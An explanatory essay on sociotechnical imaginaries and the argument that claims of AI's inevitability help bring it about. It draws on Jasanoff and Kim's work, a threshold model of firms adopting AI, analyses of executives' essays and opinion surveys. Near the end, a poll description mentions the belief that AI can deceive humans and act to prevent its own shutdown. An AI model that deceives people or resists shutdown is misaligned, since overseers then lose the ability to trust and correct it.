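# Sociotechnical imaginaries and the claim that AI is inevitable

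## What a sociotechnical imaginary is

A sociotechnical imaginary is a vision of a good future, reached through science and technology, that many people share and institutions act on. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, used the idea to describe how the United States and South Korea had each made nuclear power part of a different national story. Researchers have since applied it to energy policy, fertility treatment, smart cities and artificial intelligence.

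Suppose an executive tells doubtful staff that AI is coming whether they like it or not. We can test this as a forecast by looking at what the systems can do and who is adopting them. Scholars of technology also study it as a story in which machines advance on their own, people adjust, and the staff can decide only how gracefully to go along. The executive may gain if the staff believe the story, and some scholars argue that making such claims helps bring about what they predict. A forecast can be accurate even if it serves the person making it, so whether the claim is true is a separate question from what effect making it has.

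Many of these scholars work in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. They see a reactor or a language model as partly the product of laws, budgets and hopes, which it changes in turn. Jasanoff calls this two-way process co-production. STS scholars usually argue against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. "AI is inevitable" is a determinist claim, though a person can reject determinism in general and still think, on the evidence, that one particular technology will spread almost everywhere.

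### The definition and its parts

Jasanoff and Kim changed their wording over the years. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling's proposal for a project that began in July 2007, referred to "imagined forms of social life and social order" centred on innovative projects. The 2009 article was stricter, requiring the forms to be "collectively imagined" and to appear in "nation-specific" scientific or technological projects. In her introduction to *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), her and Kim's volume of case studies, Jasanoff defines imaginaries at greater length as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". She adds that these visions are animated by shared ideas of social life and of a social order "attainable through, and supportive of, advances in science and technology".

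The later definition no longer mentions the nation. *Interrogating the imaginary turn* (Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts, 2026) compares the two versions and points out that the later one includes actors above, below and outside the state, but still excludes many mere visions because it requires institutional backing and public performance. Corporations, professional societies and social movements can all hold an imaginary. The 2015 volume has a chapter on the agrochemical company Syngenta and another on social movements in South Korea, although most of the chapters still follow national lines, as Matthew Paskins notes in a review for the British Society for Literature and Science.

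In a passage that Carrigan (2021) discusses in *The voyages of concepts*, Jasanoff says that a vision can begin with one person or a small circle but becomes a collectively held imaginary only when a community adopts it. Institutional stabilisation means that organisations have built the vision into things that last after enthusiasm fades, such as statutes, agencies and power stations. Jasanoff's closing chapter, which Walton (2022) quotes, accordingly puts imaginaries in "a hybrid zone between the mental and the material". According to Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, a page from a master's thesis, she recommends court cases as evidence because judges have to choose between rival ideas of the good and their rulings often reproduce the dominant one.

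Public performance means that people act out the vision in front of others. One chapter of the 2015 book describes Paul Kagame's vision of rebuilding Rwanda around information technology after the genocide. When a telecentre opened there, schoolchildren sang a song and put on a comic skit about how computers would transform their lives. The skit was a performance whether or not computers later changed anything in Rwanda, so the term differs from "performative", which scholars use for a statement that changes the situation it is about.

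The future also has to be desirable, so people who share an imaginary recommend what they describe. In an early formulation, Jasanoff and her co-authors wrote that imaginaries are "at once descriptive of attainable futures, and prescriptive" of the ones people ought to attain. People expect science and technology to deliver the good society, and that society to keep supporting them. The claim that AI is inevitable is not an imaginary by itself, because someone can call AI inevitable without calling it good. It becomes part of one when speakers connect it to a vision of cured diseases and national strength, and when ministries begin to fund that vision.

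### Nuclear power in two countries

The founding comparison is between the United States and South Korea. People in both countries had long imagined nuclear power and nationhood together, but in different ways. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control, and offered the public "containment". South Korea's dominant imaginary was "atoms for development", which the state imported and then worked into its science, engineering and politics.

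Jasanoff and Kim argue that these two visions underlay very different responses to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and the spread of the anti-nuclear movement. A reactor accident undermines a promise of containment more directly than a promise of development, because a government pursuing development can treat the accident as a harm that comes with growth and carry on.

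The 2007 proposal includes a second, similar Korean case. Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated cloning researcher, had fabricated results on human stem cells. After the fraud was exposed, nearly 70 percent of South Koreans in one poll still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" to produce cloned embryos. Jasanoff and her colleagues attribute this to national aspiration, arguing that people were protecting a Korean technology against foreign competitors. They may be right, but this was one poll with a conditional question, and respondents may also have wanted cures from the research.

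It is hard to say how much the visions themselves shaped the two countries' reactions. The countries also differed in wealth, in energy supply and, for much of the period, in form of government, and any of these differences could have mattered. *Methodological Pointers*, from the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, says that this kind of interpretive comparison does not necessarily aim to find causal connections that hold across cases. The comparison is also of limited use in arguments about inevitability because both countries built reactors. It is good evidence that societies can build a technology on different terms and for different reasons, but poor evidence that they can decline it. Austria is a better case of a society declining a technology. Austrian voters refused in 1978 to let a finished nuclear plant start up, and the 2015 book has a chapter on how keeping technologies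 out became part of the country's identity.

### How an imaginary takes hold

Jasanoff describes four phases: origins, embedding, resistance and extension. A stark example in the book is Cecil Rhodes, the British mining magnate and colonial politician. TORCH's *Dreaming Ideas into the World* recounts that at 24, Rhodes dreamed of bringing "the whole uncivilized world under British rule". This was the origin phase, when the vision was still one man's fantasy. Rhodes and those who followed him embedded it in mines, farming and racially segregated buildings, which became the infrastructure of a racist state in the twentieth century. Embedding gives a vision much of its staying power, because people who stop believing in it still have to live with what was built.

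Resistance covers protest, criticism and efforts to promote a different future. Extension happens when others take up an imaginary in a new setting, usually changing it. Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025), in *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles on the concept, give the example of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's innovation model. Britain confined the model to Cambridge University, aiming to revive national leadership. Portugal turned it into a nationwide network to catch up with other countries, and Singapore made it part of a strategy of global alliances to overcome the limits of its size.

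A vision can stall at any point. In Sweden, technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere won strong backing from technical experts and some policymakers, but Hendriks and colleagues report that the vision remained unsettled because it never resonated with the wider society. Researchers know much less about how an established imaginary ends. Fewer than ten studies in the review's collection are historical, so it offers little evidence of how often confident visions of technology have faded.

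### What does not count

A vanguard vision is a future that is promoted by a small group close to a technology but has not yet become a shared imaginary. The term comes from Stephen Hilgartner's 2015 work on synthetic biology. A vanguard vision can have the same content as an imaginary, and the only difference is who has adopted it.

STS researchers would class most advertisements as "expectations", which are narrower than imaginaries. Expectations are claims about what a technology will do, which people make to attract attention, money and allies. Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference with Industry 4.0, a German label for digitally connected manufacturing. Trade associations created expectations by telling member firms what they needed it for. The imaginary was the larger picture of Germany's industrial future that these claims fitted into. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*,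 another page from the Harvard program, adds that imaginaries, unlike packages of media messages, often involve the active use of state power. An advertising campaign can still be evidence of an imaginary, especially a company's, because companies seldom publish official records of what they believe.

Imaginaries are harder to distinguish from ideologies. Jasanoff separates the two, and one difference is that an ideology need not involve technology. But Biegon and colleagues note that imaginaries are also ideological on a view that goes back to the Marxist theorist Antonio Gramsci, because whatever passes for common sense helps keep the dominant culture dominant. Critics who call AI inevitability an ideology may well be describing the same thing as critics who call it an imaginary.

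A plain prediction can be correct without supporters. For example, an engineer's estimate of chip speeds in five years can be right even if nobody else has heard it and nobody wants it to come true. Jasanoff warned researchers not to count every forecast as an imaginary.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company publishes an essay about the wonderful decades ahead, and few people take it up. According to the Harvard program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, a persuasive individual vision does not qualify as an imaginary unless other people adopt it and start working to make it real, so the essay is at most a vanguard vision. But the same page counts technology companies, such as IBM and Apple, among the institutions that have imaginaries of their own. If the company's employees hire, budget and build according to the essay, it may express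 a corporate imaginary even if the rest of the world ignores it. Researchers who use the term therefore have to specify whose imaginary they mean.

Prophecies of AI catastrophe raise a different difficulty, because nobody desires the future they describe. Jasanoff accepts that fears accompany visions of technology but thinks the effort to build new futures starts from hope. In a passage that Rudek (2021) quotes in *Capturing the invisible*, she extends the definition to visions "of resistance against the undesirable". Others use the term more broadly. The Harvard program's methods page refers to postwar "imaginaries of nuclear and biological catastrophe", which films such as *Godzilla* helped to define, and Biegon and colleagues describe research on apocalyptic imaginaries.

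The American nuclear case suggests a sensible way to decide when a warning about AI is part of a sociotechnical imaginary. Containment was a vision built around a feared disaster, and it qualified as an imaginary because it came with a regulator and a picture of a society that had the danger under control. By the same standard, a warning about AI becomes part of an imaginary when people organise around preventing the catastrophe and can say what a safe future would look like. A warning that the catastrophe will come whatever anyone does is only a prediction, because it gives people nothing to build or resist.

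### Criticisms of the concept

This latitude helps explain why critics find the concept overstretched. Hendriks and colleagues counted 1,823 publications up to December 2021 that cited the two founding works. They narrowed these to 612 peer-reviewed articles in English, then discarded half, mainly for mentioning imaginaries only in passing. The remaining 306 appeared in 150 journals, 105 of which had published just one. Biegon and colleagues complain that use of the term in security studies has also outpaced efforts to take stock of its meaning.

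Hendriks and colleagues concede that scholars can keep applying the label while losing touch with the theory behind it, but they argue that its spread has also improved the concept. Geographers, for instance, have shown how land, islands and deserts shape what people imagine, and researchers who study the future have worked out how loose visions relate to settled imaginaries. This defence is fair to the best of the literature, but it does not help a reader tell whether a given paper has found an imaginary or only named one. The conditions in the 2015 definition are more useful for that, provided authors check them.

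The harder objection concerns the words "collectively held". Carrigan asks what separates a community that adopts a vision from a lot of individuals who have influenced one another until they agree. If nothing does, then "communal" only means that an idea has spread and doesn't explain why. Carrigan also doubts that collectives are as unified as the concept implies. The Labour Party, for example, contains rival visions of its own future, and so do its factions. Rudek, whose review covers energy research, similarly objects that the definition does not explain how or why particular visions become collective.

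Hendriks and colleagues largely agree with the critics about unity. They hold that imaginaries contain paradoxes and that several can coexist in one society. They tell researchers to study how people construct a collective rather than presuppose one. They also point to work that follows this process closely, such as a study of European border technology in which visions settled through repeated experiments and projects.

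The question of evidence is less settled. The Harvard program recommends that researchers combine documents with images, interviews, observation and comparison, and it warns that official texts tend to favour the imaginations of elites. These methods can show that institutions act on a vision, but not how many of the people living under those institutions share it. Opinion surveys could measure that, at least roughly, but the program's list of methods does not include them. Anyone who claims that a whole society believes AI is inevitable needs that kind of evidence, which company documents cannot provide.

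## The argument that calling AI inevitable helps make it so

Before anyone can measure how many people believe that AI is inevitable, they have to settle what the belief is. The sentence can mean at least four things:

- AI systems will keep getting more capable.
- Someone will build whatever becomes feasible, so restraint by one company or country changes nothing.
- People and institutions will have to adopt AI.
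- AI will arrive on the terms of the firms now building it, with their business models and their preference for ever larger systems.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Capabilities could keep rising even if governments agreed to keep some systems off limits. Even if somebody is bound to build a technology, it may not spread everywhere. Austrian voters refused to start their country's nuclear reactor when other countries already had theirs. The United States and South Korea both adopted nuclear power, but on different terms.

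Critics mostly attack the claims about adoption and terms. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for "responsible, application-driven" AI research, warns researchers not to assume that people will adopt their work or that they can do without public approval. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O’Sullivan accepts that further technological change is inevitable and denies only that its direction is inevitable. The terms could still become very hard to undo. *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism* (Héder, 2021) describes "lock-in" as the ability of a few actors to force later generations onto one technological path. But a path locked in by early choices was not inevitable when people made them.

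A speaker can slide from one meaning to another, and from the progress of a technology to the role of one company, in a single sentence without arguing for any of the steps. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on his blog in 2025: "Our mission is to ensure that AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) benefits all of humanity." AGI means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A reader will probably take for granted that AI can become that capable and that somebody is going to build it, although Altman doesn't strictly predict either, since OpenAI could have this mission even if AGI never came. "All of humanity" makes everyone a recipient, whether or not they asked to be. "Ensure" gives OpenAI the job of making AGI go well, and presumably of deciding what counts as a benefit.

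People also go from saying that AI is inevitable to recommending it. In *The inevitability fetish*, the Substack writer jodi7768 distinguishes "you can't stop it" from "you should not stop it" and from the advice to make and adopt AI as fast as possible. She or he points out that nobody can stop death either, yet hardly anyone concludes that we should have more of it. So even if AI is inevitable, it doesn't follow that a school or hospital should hurry to adopt it.

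### The critics' premises

Different critics put the argument differently, but most versions fit this outline:

1. How AI develops and spreads depends on people's choices.
2. Telling people that the outcome is fixed changes what they choose.
3. The change favours the person telling them.
4. So we should examine the claim as an act as well as a forecast.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios about AI catastrophe, argues that determinists are right to stress hard constraints, such as the energy that AI systems need, but understate the role of institutions and interests. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) similarly argues that employers who cut junior roles are making a strategic decision about cost and talent, and that calling the cuts inevitable hides that decision.

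Whether AI is inevitable depends partly on whose choices are counted. One AI company can truthfully say that its rivals will go ahead whatever it does. Each rival can say the same, even though all of them together could stop, or a government with power over them could make them stop. Some of the disagreement about inevitability probably arises because executives are thinking about what one firm can do, while critics are thinking about what a society can do. The critics still have to explain how the companies would coordinate, because a choice that people can only make together is much harder to make.

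### How a prediction could change what people do

Sociologists of technology studied the effects of predictions long before the current AI boom. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* (Van Lente, 2012) describes the sociology of expectations as the study of how people produce and circulate expectations about science and technology outside official forecasting exercises. In earlier work, Van Lente showed how promises turn into requirements. Once funders and engineers accept that a technology is coming, they write it into research programmes and then have to answer for any failure to deliver it. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), an editorial that helped define the field, treats expectations as generative because they attract investment and give people a reason to prepare, which means a forecast can be performative, changing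 what it describes.

Calling AI inevitable helps make it so most directly by attracting investment. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when its value is unproven and it still needs funding. An investor who thinks AGI may never come will want a large potential return to justify the risk, while one who is sure of it only has to choose the right company. According to *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, venture capitalists and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, both want deterministic sales pitches. jodi7768 thinks that AI companies couldn't raise the money for data, computing power and energy without insisting that AI is inevitable. O'Sullivan adds that researchers go where the funding is, so other approaches to AI are neglected.

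Expectations can attract money, but neither guarantees that the technology will work. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly from fear that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed even by its own standards. The institute uses the example to warn against betting on more computing power and data, but the failure also counts against any strong version of the second premise.

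A second route is the fear of being left behind. Fast Company Middle East's *AI's dominance is not inevitable, according to a tech ethicist* describes AI advocates telling companies and workers that they will fall behind if they don't build generative AI into their operations. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) draws on a news report in which OpenAI's finance chief warns that companies slow to embrace AI will "get left behind". This pressure doesn't depend on the tool being useful, since a firm may still buy a tool it finds useless if it expects customers or investors to punish firms that don't. Governments feel the same pressure when told that a rival country will get to AGI first.

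The belief that AI is inevitable may lead regulators to hold back. AI Now Institute argues that talk of an unstoppable race gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands", and that the Biden and Trump administrations both acted as enablers of American AI firms. O'Sullivan likewise thinks that governments defer regulation to avoid handicapping their national champions. But he also complains that predictions of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, led Biden's 2023 executive order to place its strongest duties on developers of the largest models, and led Britain to set up a taskforce on extreme risks. Those may have been the wrong priorities, but they show that officials who expect powerful AI to arrive can conclude that they need more rules.

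Finally, people may give up. O'Sullivan writes of "learned helplessness", a sense that citizens cannot shape technology and must leave it to visionary engineers. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), about research on search and information retrieval, describes a milder form in which people who accept that AI is inevitable try only to moderate or delay its harms. Scholars call this narrowing of debate "foreclosure". Only surveys and experiments can show how far these claims about audiences are true.

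The clearest examples of people using inevitability to end an argument come from workplaces. Sally Wyatt (2008), in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism*, separates the determinism that scholars hold as a theory from "justificatory" determinism, which people use to defend their decisions. An employer who blames a reorganisation on new technology is using the justificatory kind, whether or not they believe the theory. Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, found that leaders of high-tech organisations publicly justified their companies' direction by invoking the "inevitability" of technology. This is good evidence that leaders use the story, but weaker evidence that the story changed what anybody did, since leaders with the power to merge two companies can usually do so whatever their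 staff believe.

Most of this literature has the same gap. *Between temporalities, imaginaries and imagination*, on how to study imagined futures, warns that researchers cannot straightforwardly link what people envision now to what happens later. Each of the four routes is plausible, but to show that one mattered in a given case, a critic would have to show what people would have done if they had expected something else.

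### A hundred firms

To make this condition more precise, imagine 100 firms deciding whether to adopt an AI tool. Ten will adopt it regardless, 80 will adopt only if they expect at least 50 adopters in total, and ten never will. Every firm hears and believes the same forecast, decides, and can then reconsider after seeing how many adopted.

If the forecast is that 10 firms will adopt, the 80 conditional firms stay out and 10 firms adopt. If the forecast is 90, the 80 join in and 90 adopt. In both cases the forecast comes true, and no one has a reason to reconsider.

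If instead 70 firms adopt regardless, 20 adopt on the same condition and 10 never do, a forecast of 90 comes true as before. After a forecast of 10, the 20 conditional firms stay out at first, but they soon adopt too because they see that 70 others have, which is more than the 50 they were waiting for. The total reaches 90 whatever the forecast.

| Adopt regardless | Adopt if they expect 50 | Never adopt | Forecast | Adopters at first | Adopters in the end |
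|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

In general, let *a* be the number of firms that adopt regardless, *c* the number that adopt conditionally and *t* the number of adopters the conditional firms are waiting for. The forecast determines the outcome only if *a* < *t* ≤ *a* + *c*. The committed firms must be too few to reach the threshold alone but enough to reach it together with the conditional firms. This condition holds with 10 committed firms but not with 70.

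A claim is performative when enough people believe the speaker and their choices depend on what they expect others to do. A consultant who forecasts 90 adopters in the market with 10 committed firms will be right about the number. If she also says that the result is inevitable, she is wrong, because a forecast of 10 would have come true too. In the market with 70 committed firms, she is right about both, even if she sells the tool. A low forecast there can only delay adoption, though the delay can still matter if a regulator uses the time.

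Someone who later counts 90 adopters cannot tell which market they are looking at without finding out why the firms adopted. A market is closer to the case with 70 committed firms when the product is something like a coding assistant that saves a firm money whatever its competitors do, and closer to the other case when boards buy software mainly to avoid looking backward. Real markets are messier than either case because firms hear competing forecasts and discount those from salespeople.

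### Who gains, and whether that matters

AI companies can gain when people believe that AI is inevitable, most obviously while they are raising money. They don't always gain, because telling voters that they will lose their jobs whatever they do is unlikely to win their goodwill. jodi7768 reports that the leading companies have been changing their message in response to American hostility towards AI, and that Altman has been speaking more optimistically about jobs ahead of OpenAI's planned stock market listing.

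Critics of the industry can be determinists too. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* includes Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of the technology companies, among those who present AI as fundamentally out of control. The third premise therefore needs to be checked for each speaker.

A speaker's interest in a claim does not make the claim false. A drug company profits from saying that its vaccine works, and the vaccine may work. This objection defeats critics who conclude that AI is not inevitable because the people calling it inevitable benefit from saying so. It does not defeat the argument above, which is only that calling AI inevitable is an act as well as a forecast. A speaker's interest is a reason to look for independent evidence and to ask what the claim is being used to justify.

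Some critics go too far. O'Sullivan writes that the fundamental question is who benefits from making us believe in AGI, not whether it is coming. But whether it is coming matters a great deal, including for the causes he supports. A union bargaining over software that manages its members needs to know whether employers will soon be able to do without those members altogether.

Critics have interests and audiences too. AI Now Institute addresses its summary to people already fighting "corporate consolidation" and "tech oligarchy", and offers them a plan for mobilising. *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* (Paris, 2026) calls refusing the inevitable "the first step to action" and also advertises Paris's new book. These interests don't make the critics wrong either. But "AI is not inevitable" can be performative too. In the market with 10 committed firms, if a campaign convinced the 80 waiting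 firms that hardly anyone would adopt, they would hold back and the prediction would come true. Paris comes close to saying so, writing that AI's ubiquity is not inevitable "if enough of us don't engage".

### How the critics differ

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), the AI Now Institute's survey of the industry, applies this argument to corporate power. It denies that the "current trajectory", meaning very large systems controlled by a few companies, is inevitable. In its account, AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that could solve anything would justify any sacrifice along the way. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres on the grounds that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. Parts of the report are out of date, notably the statement that no profitable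 uses of AI existed or were on the horizon. The core argument doesn't depend on that statement, since the report says its objection holds whether or not the technology works well.

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Emily Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it for a grant proposal in the 1950s, and people now apply it to protein-folding programs, face matching, chatbots and much else. If she is right, "AI is inevitable" has no definite subject, and a success in one field can lend credibility to an unrelated product in another. This is a useful warning about salesmanship, but it works less well against claims about large language models, because people use a single such model for translation, programming and many other tasks. Bender also calls it colonialist to assume that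 every nation must race towards the same AI future, with technology companies replacing the old empires as the leading edge of progress.

O'Sullivan makes a historical version of the argument, following the idea of superintelligence from Cold War strategists through internet forums to company boardrooms. He calls the result "the manufacture of inevitability". He notes that for decades people have put human-level AI a couple of decades away, which is soon enough to justify investment but distant enough to postpone accountability. That pattern is a good reason to distrust a predicted date given without supporting evidence, but it doesn't prove that present forecasts are wrong, because a prediction that has failed several times can still come true once the technology changes.

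### Warnings of extinction

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Nicolas Kayser-Bril extends the suspicion to warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. He argues that tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives draw attention to future dangers to make present ones look small and to make it seem that only the people building AI can cope. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the executives' warning in September 2023, praised the industry's voluntary rules moments later, and afterwards pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

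The sequence suggests planning, but Kayser-Bril has no document that shows it. He infers the motive, and thinks executives most likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. Unlike the other critics, he argues that the story is a distraction, and he never mentions inevitability.

The argument is hard to extend this way because many people who give these warnings want development to stop. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticizes two publications as leading predictions of doom, one of which is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's title is a conditional, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make sure that nobody builds it. They accept the critics' first premise, that the outcome depends on choices, and hope their prediction will change those choices enough to keep it from coming true. Paris is therefore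 mistaken to write that even those who foresee a grim future advise people to acquiesce.

Kayser-Bril acknowledges that executives signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a moratorium on new language models, but says that none of them kept to it. This is a fair charge against Elon Musk, who was founding his own AI company when he signed. It doesn't apply to the many academics who signed, or to campaigners who don't sell AI models.

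The AI Now Institute has a better reply: warnings can help the industry whatever the speaker intends. Warnings that describe AI as all-powerful may attract customers and feed the idea of an arms race with China. OpenAI began in 2015 with a statement about how much damage human-level AI might do, and later became one of the companies racing to build it. But warnings also have effects that work against the industry, including the rules for large models that O'Sullivan complains about. A critic who makes this argument has to show that the money and customers the warnings brought in outweigh the harm to the industry from regulation and public distrust.

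## What studies of texts, opinion and behaviour have found

Some critics argue that calling AI inevitable helps make it so. To support this, they need evidence that influential people call AI inevitable, that audiences believe them, and that the belief changes what audiences do. Researchers have collected a good deal of evidence that influential people call AI inevitable, but very little about what audiences do after hearing it.

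### Two essays from 2024

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic. Both essays date from autumn 2024. Altman's is about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's is about ten times that length. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording builds authority and leaves out alternatives, and finds four rhetorical moves in both essays.

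One pattern Barkett identifies is self-exemption, in which a writer criticises grand prophecies and then makes one. Amodei complains about people who discuss the future of AI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then forecasts doubled lifespans and an end to most cancers. The evidence that Altman does this is weaker. Barkett cites his remark that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", which concedes a risk but doesn't reject prophecy.

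Teleological naturalization means presenting AGI as the next stage of a progression that was already under way. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and adds that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett points out that a path has a destination whether or not anyone chooses to walk it. This is a fair reading of the metaphor, but Altman's list of what paves the path also includes human will, which people can withhold.

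In qualified acknowledgment, the writer raises a problem and quickly dismisses it. Altman admits that AI will change jobs, then says "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do". Finally, implicit indispensability makes a company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Neither essay mentions competitors or revenue. Barkett argues that both writers use a "we" that sometimes means humanity and sometimes the firm. When Altman writes that "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into computer chips, he credits all of humanity.

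Amodei writes that basic moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get humanity there sooner. Barkett treats this as a direct statement of teleology and does not discuss the hedge, which turns a certainty into a likelihood. Barkett counts a hedge as genuine if it limits the claims around it, and this one arguably does, because Amodei also describes democracy as fragile and says people must fight for liberal values. Amodei is also using "inevitably" here about democracy. He expects AI to speed up a political trend, but does not claim in this passage that AI itself is inevitable.

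Barkett also concludes that the two companies' position, and not only their leaders' personalities, pushes the leaders to write this way, because rivals with good reasons to sound different produced the same structure. Two essays are weak evidence for this. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so he and Altman may have picked up the same habits there. A comparison with an equally optimistic writer who doesn't run an AI company would help.

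Barkett admits there is no evidence of whether readers accepted, resisted or reinterpreted the essays. Barkett describes them as attempts to establish an imaginary, which makes them vanguard visions.

### More executives, and four governments

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), a larger study, gives a less uniform picture. Pérez-Urbina analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, looking for the doctrine, which is an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. He labelled sentences as supporting or opposing it and gave each text two scores. The adherence score subtracts the opposing material from the supporting material, and the balance score shows how evenly matched they are. A text that argues both sides equally would have an adherence score near zero and a high balance score. This method makes it harder to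 build a case from hand-picked quotations, although labelling the sentences still requires judgement.

Executives' dominant message combined utopian promises with claims of inevitable progress, and support for it generally grew after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Executives also tended to acknowledge a risk just before proposing more technology as the answer, much as Barkett found. But they differed widely from one another, and the differences grew after ChatGPT. This counts somewhat against the idea that running an AI company compels people to write in a particular way. Barkett restricts the idea to companies in the position of OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves only two cases to test it on.

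Governments were calling AI inevitable before ChatGPT was released. In *Talking AI into Being*, published in 2022, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, but they described quite different national futures, much as the United States and South Korea had done with nuclear power. They also treated inevitability as a reason for the state to step in and lead, so the claim does not always encourage passivity.

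Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments help lock in these futures by funding them heavily. This is plausible, because laboratories and suppliers come to depend on public money and will resist losing it. But a strategy document can only show what a government planned. To establish lock-in, researchers would have to find governments that later had good reason to change course but could not. They would also have to rule out that ministers had already decided to fund AI and called it inevitable to justify the expense.

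### German pupils and "AI resignation"

*When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) describes "AI resignation" among young people, a feeling that AI is overpowering and that they can do little to shape the future. The idea came from workshops in 2024 and 2025 with German pupils aged 15 to 18. One pupil had always wanted to become an architect but was no longer sure, thinking AI would probably soon be able to do the work. Another thought everyone was "just getting dumber" by relying on tools like ChatGPT. Many had set limits on their screen time and then switched them off.

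These pupils had heard that AI was inevitable, but they had also spent years using phones, social media and, more recently, chatbots. A teenager who keeps overriding an app lock has learned from experience that the app is hard to resist, and could have done so without hearing any story about the future. The would-be architect may have absorbed such a story, or may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from what AI can already do. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to compare pupils who had heard the story but hardly used the technology with heavy users who had not heard it, and few German teenagers are likely to fit either description.

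Siebold and colleagues define AI resignation as a product of both the technology and the narrative, which makes the problem worse. The workshops also covered AI narratives, so some pupils may have picked up the language of inevitability there.

Siebold and colleagues argue that resignation makes the prediction come true, because resigned people keep using systems they distrust. The workshops cannot show this, since they recorded only what pupils said. The article also cites surveys that found young people more politically engaged than earlier generations, so any resignation about AI has not put them off politics altogether.

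### Expecting AI and wanting to control it

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, offers evidence against the idea that expecting AI makes people give up on controlling it, which might leave those surest of its arrival the least interested in restraint. Seventy-five percent of respondents expected someone to develop "expert-level AI", which the pollsters described as autonomous systems that match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. Sixty-seven percent expected "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best people at almost every cognitive task.

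The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 49 percent of Americans surveyed expected expert-level AI within two years, but only 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development.

Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do. In the table, "hold back" means respondents want companies never to develop expert-level AI, or to wait until they can show it is safe and controllable.

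| Knowledge score | Expect expert-level AI | Would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| High | 86% | 71% |
| Moderate | 74% | 58% |
| Low | 59% | 45% |

If 75 percent expect expert-level AI and 73 percent want slow, heavily regulated development, at least 48 percent (75 + 73 − 100) hold both views. The exact overlap can't be calculated from these group averages.

The pattern across knowledge groups is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents gained marks for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so the high scorers were partly people who already saw AI as powerful and hard to control. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development. The poll's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, also had a stake in the results, since it published the poll alongside a call to prohibit superintelligence.

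The poll also does not rule out a milder kind of foreclosure, in which people who expect AI ask for rules because they think a ban is hopeless. Thirty percent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while 17 percent said the same of expert-level AI, which more people expected. That fits the theory, but superhuman AI also sounds more dangerous, which could explain the difference by itself.

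A survey with no such sponsor also found strong demand for regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's topline report on artificial intelligence (2026), 68 percent of 1,320 American adults said in June and July that government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 percent said it had done too much. The share saying "too little" had been 65 percent in the spring, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent, a change too large to attribute to chance. The survey did not include a question about whether AI was inevitable, and people can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills. Still, the increase suggests that the public has not stopped trying to influence what gets built.

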